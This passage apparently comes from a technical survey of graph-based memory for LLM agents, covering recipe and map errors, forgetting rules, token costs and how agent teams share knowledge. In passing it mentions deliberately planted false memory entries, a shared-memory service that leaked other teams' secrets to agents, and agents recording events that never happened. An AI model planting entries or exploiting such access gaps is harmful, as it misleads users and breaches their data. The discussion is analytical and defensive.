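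The agent can correct a rule only if it can carry out the test. ADAM, the earlier agent from Yu and Lu, tries each new item with a large supply of every known material, which in this comparison meant eight of each, including gold. The program that controlled the player never collected more than seven pieces of gold in one game, so ADAM never tried a new item. XENON had similar trouble with redstone. It learned none of the six redstone recipes with that controller, five with a more capable one, and all six in a text version of the game where every valid action succeeds. Poor execution therefore harms both kinds of graph, by adding errors to GraphMind's map and by preventing XENON from removing errors in its recipes.

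### When the rules change

A correct manual becomes wrong if the world changes. In *Mars*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2024) built the altered Crafter worlds that Zhou and colleagues later used to test WALL-E 2.0. They compared ReAct with an agent that also kept a library of plans that had worked. Both used a GPT-4 model from early 2024. The table shows the average reward over nine runs.

| World | ReAct | With a library of successful plans |
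|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Crafter | 7.7 | 8.0 |
| Changed terrain | 7.4 | 9.5 |
| Changed requirements for materials and tools | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| Terrain, dangers and requirements all changed | 0.7 | −0.5 |

If anything, the library helped the agent until the requirements changed, and then it made the agent perform worse. The agent had filled the library during five practice games in the same altered world, so it wasn't out of date. But it held only successful plans, and a plan can succeed without showing why. If mining stone happens to yield the wood that a plan called for, the library stores the plan but not the rule that mining stone yields wood.

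Tang and colleagues also gave ReAct the true rules of each world. ReAct's reward hardly changed in ordinary Crafter (7.7 without the rules and 7.9 with them), but it rose from 1.5 to 4.9 in a world with altered dangers and requirements. The model could use rules that contradicted its expectations, but not as well as familiar ones. Current models would probably do better, as Claude Opus 5 did with the rules of unfamiliar puzzles.

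To notice a change by itself, an agent must first give up a belief that its own experience supports. Under XENON's counting method, an action that has worked ten times must fail twelve times before the agent drops it, so the more reliable a rule was, the longer the agent takes to notice a change.

The agent also needs to know what kind of rule has changed. Lee and colleagues tested a version of XENON that corrected recipes but not actions. It learned 84% of the recipes in the ordinary game, but 12% when they changed how the player obtains some items, for example by smelting instead of crafting.

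### How each error shows itself

| Error | First sign | Who can correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing rule | An action fails although the agent meets every listed requirement | The agent, if it can store what it finds out; otherwise whoever wrote the graph |
| Wrong rule | The same action fails in every game | The same; a program can also find some errors in advance, such as cycles |
| Changed rule | An action that used to work stops working | The agent, after enough failures |
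| Outdated location | The object isn't where the graph puts it | The agent, by looking again, if its update can remove a fact because something is absent |
| False or duplicate room | Often none until a route goes wrong | A program that tracks movement or merges rooms; rarely the LLM that made the error |

Errors in a fixed graph affect the agent in every game, but a person can find them once and correct them permanently. Errors that the agent writes during play differ from run to run, so they are harder to reproduce. They disappear when the next game starts with an empty graph. A household robot keeps its graph, so a duplicate entry for the kitchen could stay there for months.

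### What upkeep costs

GraphMind pays for its graph at every step. Shin and colleagues report the tokens per step for the agent with the graph and for the version with a flat list of observations, along with the average number of steps each took. Their totals count one of the five voting calls, and the other four add about 15,000 input tokens and 6,700 output tokens. For nine rooms, the figures come to:

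| | Graph, one vote counted | Graph, all five votes | Flat list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens per step | 10,800 | 25,800 | 4,900 |
| Output tokens per step | 3,300 | 10,000 | 800 |
| Steps | 46 | 46 | 70 |
| Input tokens per run | 497,000 | 1,191,000 | 346,000 |
| Output tokens per run | 151,000 | 462,000 | 57,000 |

Shin and colleagues describe the cost of a whole run as comparable for the agent with the graph and the agent with the list, because the graph saves steps. With one vote, the agent with the graph uses 44% more input tokens than the agent with the list. With all five votes, it uses about 3.4 times as many input tokens and about eight times as many output tokens.

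The reported costs imply prices of roughly $0.30 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens. At those prices, a nine-room run would cost about $1.50 with the graph and $0.25 with the list. The success rates for putting two objects together were 67% with the graph and 37% with the list. If that task takes the same number of steps, each success costs about $2.30 with the graph and $0.70 with the list. The graph is therefore worth the money only where a failed attempt is expensive or the agent can't try again.

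The five voting calls use the same prompt, so a discount for repeated text would lower the cost of input but not output. A program that skipped the vote whenever no door was ahead would save much more.

AriGraph uses about 6,000 input tokens per step, compared with the 4,000 that Anokhin and colleagues report for a similarity search and 3,800 for a running summary. A prompt with the full history reaches 14,000 tokens at step 150. If it grows evenly from nothing, it passes 6,000 at about step 64, but its running total stays below AriGraph's until about step 129, so the full history uses fewer tokens in shorter games.

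### When the graph stops growing

The number of triples in AriGraph increases quickly while the agent explores and then levels off. To check that this didn't depend on good play, Anokhin and colleagues also had the agent choose its actions at random in the cleaning game. The graph again grew fastest during exploration and more slowly in familiar rooms. It also grew more slowly when a better LLM wrote the triples, perhaps because a better model is less likely to store the same fact twice in different words.

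The graph's size levels off because the game is finite. Once the agent has seen every room, there is almost nothing left to add, and when an object moves, its new location replaces the old one. But AriGraph's other layer, the full text of past observations, grows by one entry per step for as long as the agent runs.

An assistant that talks to people for years has no such limit, because its users keep mentioning new people, plans and things. The 2026 study *Selective Forgetting* tested a rule for dropping what is least likely to matter. A program gives each node a score, which is a weighted sum of four parts:

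| Part | Weight | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Recency | 0.35 | Time since the system last used the node; the value halves every 90 days |
| Frequency | 0.25 | How often the system has used it, on a logarithmic scale |
| Centrality | 0.20 | How many edges it has, on a logarithmic scale |
| Age | 0.20 | Messages since the system created it; the value halves every 1,000 messages |

The system deletes nodes that score below 0.10, along with all their edges. Suppose someone mentions once where the fuse box is, and the assistant handles 1,000 messages every 90 days. If the node has almost no edges and nobody asks about it, its score starts near 0.55 and falls below 0.10 after about 220 days. The assistant can then no longer retrieve the fuse box's location.

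A well-connected node can stay forever. If centrality runs from 0 to 1, a value of 0.5 adds 0.10 to the node's total, which can't fall below that however long the node goes unused. The rule also removes whole nodes without checking whether individual facts are true, so the outdated (key, is on, table) stays as long as the assistant keeps using the key and the table.

The researchers loaded the conversation histories for all 500 test questions into one graph and applied the rule once at the end. It removed 2,653 of 27,021 nodes, or 9.8%, and shrank the file from 441 to 399 megabytes. The share of correct answers fell from 30.0% to 28.4%. The 95% confidence interval for this change runs from a loss of 3.8 points to a gain of 0.6, so the drop may be due to chance.

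The deleted nodes averaged less than one edge each, compared with 3.4 for the whole graph. The search moves along edges, so it would rarely have reached them anyway. The study didn't try deleting the same number of nodes at random, so we can't tell whether the rule works better than random deletion. The researchers also set the weights in advance and tried no others.

Graph size lowered accuracy far more than forgetting did. The system answered 45.4% of questions correctly when each question had a graph built only from its own conversations, but 30.0% when everything was in one graph, probably because the search then found similar entries from unrelated conversations. Deleting a tenth of the nodes recovered none of this loss. One person's history would contain fewer unrelated conversations, so the loss might be smaller in practice. Since 441 megabytes is little for a modern computer, a more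 precise search would help a large graph more than a smaller file would.

### Forgetting without deleting

In their survey of personal memory, Nguyen and colleagues distinguish forgetting from deleting. A system that forgets makes an entry less detailed or harder to retrieve but keeps some form of it. ScrapMem, for example, stores memories as scrapbook pages and lowers the resolution of older ones. Kumiho keeps every version of a memory and leaves outdated ones out of searches unless someone asks for them. If the fuse box turns out to matter, such a system can still find it.

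Sometimes the system has to delete information entirely, for example when a user asks it to. Removing the original message isn't enough, because the system may have derived other facts from it. Suppose an assistant read three messages about salads and concluded that the user is a vegetarian. If the user deletes the messages, the assistant can keep using that conclusion with nothing left to support it. The system can find such conclusions only if it has recorded which facts came from which messages. These records also help to clean up after someone plants false entries on purpose, which is possible wherever an agent stores what other people write. Nguyen and colleagues consider it an open question how reliably current systems delete everything derived from deleted information.

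## How do agents share what they know through graphs?

When several agents work on one task, each sees a different part of the world. Suppose one agent in the small house reads the notice saying that the iron key opens the cellar, while another sees the key on a table in the kitchen. They can get into the cellar only if one shares what it knows with the other.

In DAMCS, the system that Yang, Chen and colleagues built for teams in Crafter, agents share what they know by sending messages. Each agent has its own graph, which no other agent can read, and the agents send each other short reports in a fixed format. In other systems, all agents write to one common graph. This removes the need for reports, but the designers have to decide what happens when two agents disagree.

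### A team looking for a diamond

Yang, Chen and colleagues turned Crafter into a game for any number of players. Each player has its own view, health and inventory, and all start at the centre of the map. The team has to get a diamond as quickly as possible, and the game ends when any agent mines one.

The tools take five pieces of wood, five stones, one coal and one iron in all. Several agents can collect these at once, but the team still has to make its three pickaxes in order. A new "share" action lets an agent give materials or tools to another.

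An agent can also name a resource, and a navigation program walks the agent to it. In the game log that Yang, Chen and colleagues published, the program plots a 44-step route to a diamond at the start of the game, although a Crafter player sees only a few squares in each direction. The program therefore seems to have access to the whole map, so the agents' memories don't have to record where things are.

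### What each agent remembers

An agent's graph contains experience nodes, goal nodes and long-term-goal nodes. The agent adds to it as it plays:

1. It gathers its current view, the messages from other agents, and its health, location and inventory.
2. A program compares its goal with the crafting rules and reports what is missing. In the log, the first agent learns that it needs one more piece of wood for a wood pickaxe.
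3. The agent reads the summary stored at its most recent goal node. The summary covers the long-term goal, the current goal, past goals and recent experiences.
4. GPT-4o receives all of this and fills in a form. It reflects on the last action, names its goals, decides whom to help, chooses the next action and writes a short summary.
5. A program stores the answer as a new experience node and links it to the goal the agent was pursuing. If the goal has changed, the program creates a new goal node and connects it to the previous one. Long-term-goal nodes group these goals.

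The edges record the order and purpose of events. They show that the agent collected coal after placing the table and that both were steps toward the iron pickaxe, but they don't connect the coal to a place. The model has to pick each goal from a list of 11 and each long-term goal from a list of seven, so the graph can't have two names for the same goal.

Every agent has the same hand-programmed crafting rules for step 2. Only the record of goals and experiences grows during play.

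### What travels between agents

A message from agent i has the form

m_i = g_i(o_i, rs_i, c_i, rq_i)

where o_i is what the agent observes, including its status, rs_i is the resources it has available, c_i is its short-term goal and rq_i is any request for help. No part of the graph travels. When a message arrives, the receiving agent's model reads it and answers a set of questions about cooperation, such as which agent needs help, what it needs, whether the agent can help now, and how help from others changes its own plan. The answers go into the receiver's own graph, so it stores its own interpretation of the news. *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), a survey of memory in AI systems, likewise describes DAMCS agents as keeping individual memories.

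The agents help each other in a fixed order, each assisting the agent before it and the leader, who makes and hands out the tools. This keeps the number of messages low, but it also means that the designers largely determine how the team is organised. In the published six-agent game, the prompts assign the main roles before the first move, although Yang, Chen and colleagues conclude that their agents assign roles dynamically during play. Agent 0 must make the tools and give the iron pickaxe to agent 5, agents 1 to 4 must supply agent 0 and each other, and agent 5 must head for a diamond immediately.

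### What the graph and the messages were worth

The table shows the average number of steps until any agent in the team reached each goal. All agents used GPT-4o, and the numbers after the ± are standard deviations.

| Agents | Memory | Messages | First iron | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | List of past actions | – | 77 | 281 | 335 ± 95 |
| 1 | Graph | – | 55 | 119 | 140 ± 36 |
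| 2 | Graph | No | 68 | 120 | 150 ± 32 |
| 2 | Graph | Yes | 64 | 112 | 121 ± 30 |
| 6 | Graph | No | 63 | 119 | 141 ± 22 |
| 6 | Graph | Yes | 63 | 82 | 85 ± 18 |

Without messages, graph memory gave the teams no advantage over a single agent, and six agents took as long as one. Yang, Chen and colleagues explain that silent agents often worked on the same task or competed for the same piece of wood. With messages, six agents needed 39% fewer steps than one agent with the same memory, and two agents needed 14% fewer.

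The paper's headline figures are much larger, at 63% fewer steps for two agents and 74% for six, but they compare the teams with the single agent that had only a list of its past actions. The team of six took 249 fewer steps than that agent, and the single agent with graph memory took 195 fewer without any teamwork. Those 195 steps reflect more than the graph, because the agent with graph memory also got the program's feedback on the crafting rules. The true gap between the two single agents may be larger, because the agent with the list reached the diamond in only 60% of its games, and the average presumably leaves out the others.

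The paper reports ten runs per version, but its results are consistent with five. Every average for the agents with graph memory is a multiple of 0.2, and no ten whole numbers have the average and spread reported for the single agent's first task. Assuming five runs, the effect of messages is about four standard errors with six agents, so it is almost certainly real, but only about 1.5 with two agents, so it could easily be due to chance.

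With six agents, almost all of the gain came late in the game. The silent and communicating teams both got their first iron after 63 steps. The communicating team then made its iron pickaxe 37 steps before the silent team did. It mined the diamond less than four steps after making the pickaxe, compared with 21 steps for the silent team. Agent 5 had probably been waiting beside the diamond, since its walk took 44 steps and the others needed 82 to make the pickaxe. Its prompt sent it there, so the gain came from the assigned roles and the option to hand over a tool as well as from the messages.

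The researchers did not run two comparisons that would help separate these effects. Giving messages to agents without a graph would show whether a team needs the graph at all, and freezing each agent's graph partway through the game would test the value of updating it. The researchers also counted steps rather than total actions. The team finishes faster, but its six agents take 512 actions between them over 85 steps, compared with 140 for the single agent.

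As of February 2026, Yang, Chen and colleagues had not posted a revised version of their February 2025 paper. Their project page describes a version of the game for up to 100 agents, but the published results cover at most six.

### Three ways to share

Agents can share knowledge by sending messages, by using one common graph, or by sending each other pieces of their own graphs (subgraphs). In the house, the agent in the kitchen could send the message "I see an iron key on the table". It could also write (key, is on, table) and (table, is in, kitchen) into a graph that both agents use, or send these two triples to the other agent, which would add them to its own graph.

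| | Messages | Common graph | Subgraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an agent receives | A short report | Whatever it looks up | Triples to merge into its own graph |
| Names must match between | Nobody, if the model can interpret the report | All writers | Sender and receiver |
| A correction has to reach | Everyone who got the report | One place | Everyone who holds a copy |
| Example | DAMCS | Optimus-1, G-Memory | G-Memory, in part |

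The copies of Optimus-1 that practise in parallel all add recipes to one common graph. This works without any rule for conflicts because the recipes hold in every world and the agents only add to the graph. If one copy adds a set of recipes A and another adds B, then

(G ∪ A) ∪ B = (G ∪ B) ∪ A

so the order doesn't matter. Locations are harder, because an update deletes one fact and adds another. If one agent moves the key from the table to the drawer and another later moves it from the drawer to a shelf, a system that processes these updates in the wrong order will end up with the key in the drawer.

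Subgraphs keep the relations between facts, which a short report may lose, and each agent can still use its graph when it has no contact with the others. But the receiving agent has to match the names in a subgraph with its own. GraphMind numbers rooms as it discovers them, so two GraphMind agents exploring the same building could use the number 2 for different rooms. Merging their maps would require recognizing a room that both have seen, and a single agent already makes its worst mistakes when recognizing rooms it has seen before. In G-Memory, the closest published case, agents get subgraphs from a common store instead of from each other.

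### A common graph of past teamwork

Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *G-Memory*, built a memory that a whole team of agents uses. It has three connected graphs:

- The interaction graph of a task contains everything the agents said to each other. An edge leads from one statement to another that it prompted.
- The query graph contains past tasks, each marked as failed or resolved, with edges between related tasks.
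- The insight graph contains general lessons, each linked to the tasks that support it.

When a new task arrives, the system finds the one or two most similar past tasks and adds their neighbours in the query graph. It then looks up the lessons that these tasks support. It also takes the conversations from the most relevant tasks, and an LLM shortens each one to its important part. Another LLM call selects what to give each agent based on its role.

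For example, a team had to put a clean cloth on a countertop. The system found an earlier task, putting a clean egg in a microwave, in which one agent had tried to put the egg in before cleaning it and a second agent had stopped the first. The new team received that part of the conversation.

G-Memory adds new conversations and lessons to its graph only when a task is over, so an agent that finds the key can't use the graph to tell its teammates during that task. The survey *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes this store of experience from the network that carries messages during the current task. The graph is like one learned between episodes, except that the agents share it.

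Zhang and colleagues tested it with GPT-4o-mini in three existing frameworks for running agent teams. The scores are averages over five benchmarks, covering household tasks, science tasks, strategy games and two kinds of factual question.

| Framework | No memory | Memory from Voyager | Memory from ChatDev | G-Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen | 48.3 | 53.5 | 46.2 | 57.2 |
| DyLAN | 43.1 | 47.9 | 38.2 | 50.9 |
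| MacNet | 42.0 | 47.1 | 41.5 | 52.0 |

G-Memory did best in all three, but Voyager's memory, designed for a single agent, brought more than half of the gain. The memory from ChatDev, a framework for agent teams, made all three slightly or clearly worse. It stores only the results of past tasks, which Zhang and colleagues consider too little for tasks that require actions.

Retrieving more shared memory didn't always help. With a somewhat larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, the score in the strategy games fell from 55.2 to 49.8 when the search went two steps through the query graph instead of one. Zhang and colleagues suspect the wider search brought in irrelevant lessons.

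Zhang and colleagues also tested the lessons and the past conversations separately, on the strategy games and on checking factual claims. With AutoGen, agents scored 54.5 in the games with only the conversations and 50.0 with only the lessons. On the factual claims, they scored 63.3 with only the conversations and 68.8 with only the lessons. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the conversations matter slightly more. But the average score fell less with only the lessons than with only the conversations, which suggests that the lessons matter more.

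### Agreeing on names and settling conflicts

A graph that several agents share and update during a task needs rules that a private graph doesn't. Even names that work well for one agent can become ambiguous. For example, AriGraph records a key that its agent has picked up as (key, is in, inventory). With two agents, this triple wouldn't show which one has the key, so the graph would need something like (key, is held by, agent 1).

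The names of relations also matter, because a program uses them to find contradictions. A key can be on only one piece of furniture at a time, so two different values for "is on" contradict each other, but two values for "opens" don't, because a key may open several doors. In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) tested MemClaw, a commercial memory service for groups of agents. Some of the researchers work for the company behind it. MemClaw stores each memory as text, optionally with a triple, and looks for contradictions only among relations that it treats as having a single value. In an early version of the test, the researchers named a relation "deployment region", which wasn't on MemClaw's list of such relations, so the service skipped the check without any warning. The check worked for the relation "region".

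In the final test, the service received 200 pairs of contradictory facts, some one after the other and some at the same moment. In the 90 pairs where both facts got into the store, the service always marked one as outdated and linked it to its replacement within about six seconds. But it rejected 206 of the 400 facts before they reached this check, because another filter removes new entries that closely resemble existing ones. If the store already contained "the key is on the table", such a filter could reject "the key is on the shelf" as too similar and keep the outdated fact.

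This danger is real, but the test probably exaggerates it. The totals imply that the service rejected both facts in 96 pairs and only one fact in 14 pairs. A filter that mistook the second fact for a repeat of the first would reject only one fact per pair. The repetitive test sentences, which Margalit and colleagues also mention, are a better explanation for the double rejections.

The test also checked only that one fact replaced the other, not that the remaining fact was true. Suppose agent A sees a key on the table but reports it only after agent B has taken the key and reported doing so. If the graph keeps the fact it received last, it will wrongly show the key on the table. A better rule is to keep the fact that was observed last. Zep's graph already stores observation times separately from recording times, and in a game every agent could report the step at which it saw something.

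Even correct timestamps can't resolve a conflict if one agent misread what it saw. In that case, the graph could keep both claims, with their sources, until an agent looks again.

Few tools let several agents edit one graph at the same time. *Enabling multi-agent collaboration in knowledge graph environments* identifies this gap and introduces GraphWorld, a test environment in which agents can create, change and delete nodes and edges.

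### Who wrote it, and who may read it

Recording who contributed a fact helps other agents judge it and helps control access to it. *Collaborative Memory* (Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses such records for both purposes. Its memories are pieces of text, some private to one user and some shared. Each has a permanent record of when it was created, which user and agents contributed to it, and which resources, such as databases, they used. Two graphs store the permissions, one linking users to the agents they may use and the other linking agents to the resources they may access.

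When agent a works for user u at time t, it may read these memories:

M(u, a, t) = { m : A(m) ⊆ A(u, t) and R(m) ⊆ R(a, t) }

Here A(m) is the set of agents that contributed to memory m, and R(m) is the set of resources they used. A(u, t) is the set of agents that user u may use at time t, and R(a, t) is the set of resources that agent a may access at that time. Suppose a finance agent stores an answer from the payroll database. Another user can retrieve it only if they may use the finance agent and the agent working for them may access the payroll database. If a manager withdraws either permission, the memory no longer appears in that user's searches, but it remains in the store.

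Rezazadeh and colleagues tested sharing with five users who asked questions about 609 news articles. When half of the questions overlapped between users, agents with shared memory searched the articles 61% less often than agents with separate memories. Accuracy was above 90% with shared memory and slightly lower without it. The savings come mostly from not looking up the same thing twice, so a team whose members work on unrelated questions would save less. In a test where permissions changed over time, users reached only the agents and resources they were allowed to use. Rezazadeh and colleagues note that real companies have many more users and faster changes. An LLM also decides what to remove from a memory before sharing it, and it can make mistakes.

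MemClaw had more trouble controlling access. Margalit and colleagues set up four teams of six agents and had each agent search for secrets that belonged to a team or to a single agent. The search returned the secret in 72 of the 164 cases where the agent shouldn't have found it. In a separate test, none of 80 searches from outside a team found that team's facts, so the protection depended on the kind of request. Agents could also read another team's record if they knew its number, because the program checked only that the agent belonged to the same customer. The company fixed this within a day, and in a new test all 36 forbidden requests failed.

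*AIM* (2026) applies the access rules in the search index, so that a search on behalf of one user can't return another user's private memories. Simpler systems use roles, as in *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026): an owner controls a shared workspace, a steward can edit it, and a viewer can only read it and add their own data. According to *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), most frameworks for agent teams share either everything or nothing.

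A shared memory also becomes less useful when access rules hide too much or when information is deleted. *GateMem* (2026) tested shared memories on 91 long conversations with several participants. Across the systems and models, it found a consistent tension between giving useful answers, respecting access rules and forgetting what people had asked to delete.

### How one agent's mistake reaches the others

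In MemClaw, teammates found a new fact in 117 of 120 searches, and in a test with eight facts, the first search after a fact was written always found it. Margalit and colleagues used correct facts, but a shared graph would spread false ones just as efficiently.

Errors like GraphMind's false rooms could be serious in a shared map. If each update had a 1% chance of adding a false room, six agents making 46 updates each to the same map would have a 94% chance of adding at least one, compared with 37% for a single agent, and all six would plan their routes from the faulty map. But six agents would also have more chances to notice that a room doesn't exist, and a single correction would fix the map for all of them.

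Mistakes spread less easily when each agent keeps a private graph. DAMCS prompts its model to write each summary in the past tense, as if the next action had already happened, which encourages it to record events that never took place. At step 0 of the published game, before any agent had moved, agent 3 wrote that it had gathered wood and stone and had failed to help agent 0 for lack of resources. Its inventory was empty, but the summary went into its own memory. Because messages have separate fields for resources and current goals, the other agents didn't need to rely on this account of the past. But if a false claim gets into a message, every receiver may store a copy, and a later correction has to reach all of them.

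Agents can also mistake a repeated claim for independent evidence. If agent 1 reports that the key is in the shed and agent 2 passes this on, agent 3 has two reports, but a record of sources would show that both go back to agent 1. MemClaw keeps such records. Margalit and colleagues built 50 chains of four memories, each memory derived from the one before, and MemClaw traced every chain back to its start with the right author for each memory. To clean up after a mistake, a program would have to follow the links forward, from a false fact to everything that agents derived from it. The stored links make this possible, but the test didn't include it.

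A team can also check new facts before they reach the common graph. In *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems*, a colleague who loads a shared workspace edits a separate draft, so a mistake doesn't change the published version. Similarly, each agent in a team could keep new observations in a private graph and add them to the common graph once a second agent or a program has confirmed them. The delay would matter little for a recipe, which stays the same, but a lot for the location of a key that someone is carrying, which could change before it is confirmed.

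### What a fixed common graph offers

If every agent has a copy of the same fixed graph, the agents never have to settle conflicts between copies, and no agent can damage another's knowledge with a wrong update. DAMCS stores its crafting rules this way. All six agents know what each tool requires, so when agent 0 sends a short message with its goal and supplies, agent 1 can tell what agent 0 still needs. The agents also choose the names of materials, tools and goals from fixed lists, so a request for a "stone pickaxe" means the same thing to sender and receiver.

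A fixed vocabulary is useful even when the facts change. L3M+P's file of permitted facts and OntoPlan's schema of things and relations were both made for planning by a single robot, but they would let several robots write to one graph without inventing different names for the same relation. The schema could also state which relations have only one value, which MemClaw's test shows is important.

But a fixed graph doesn't record what happens during play, so agent 0 can't learn from it that agent 3 has found iron or that someone has already placed a table. In DAMCS, the teams that did not communicate had the same crafting rules as the others, and their agents still got in each other's way. An error in a fixed graph also affects the whole team in the same way. If the rules gave the wrong number of stones for a furnace, all six agents would fail at the same point, and none would have a correct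 copy from which the others could learn.
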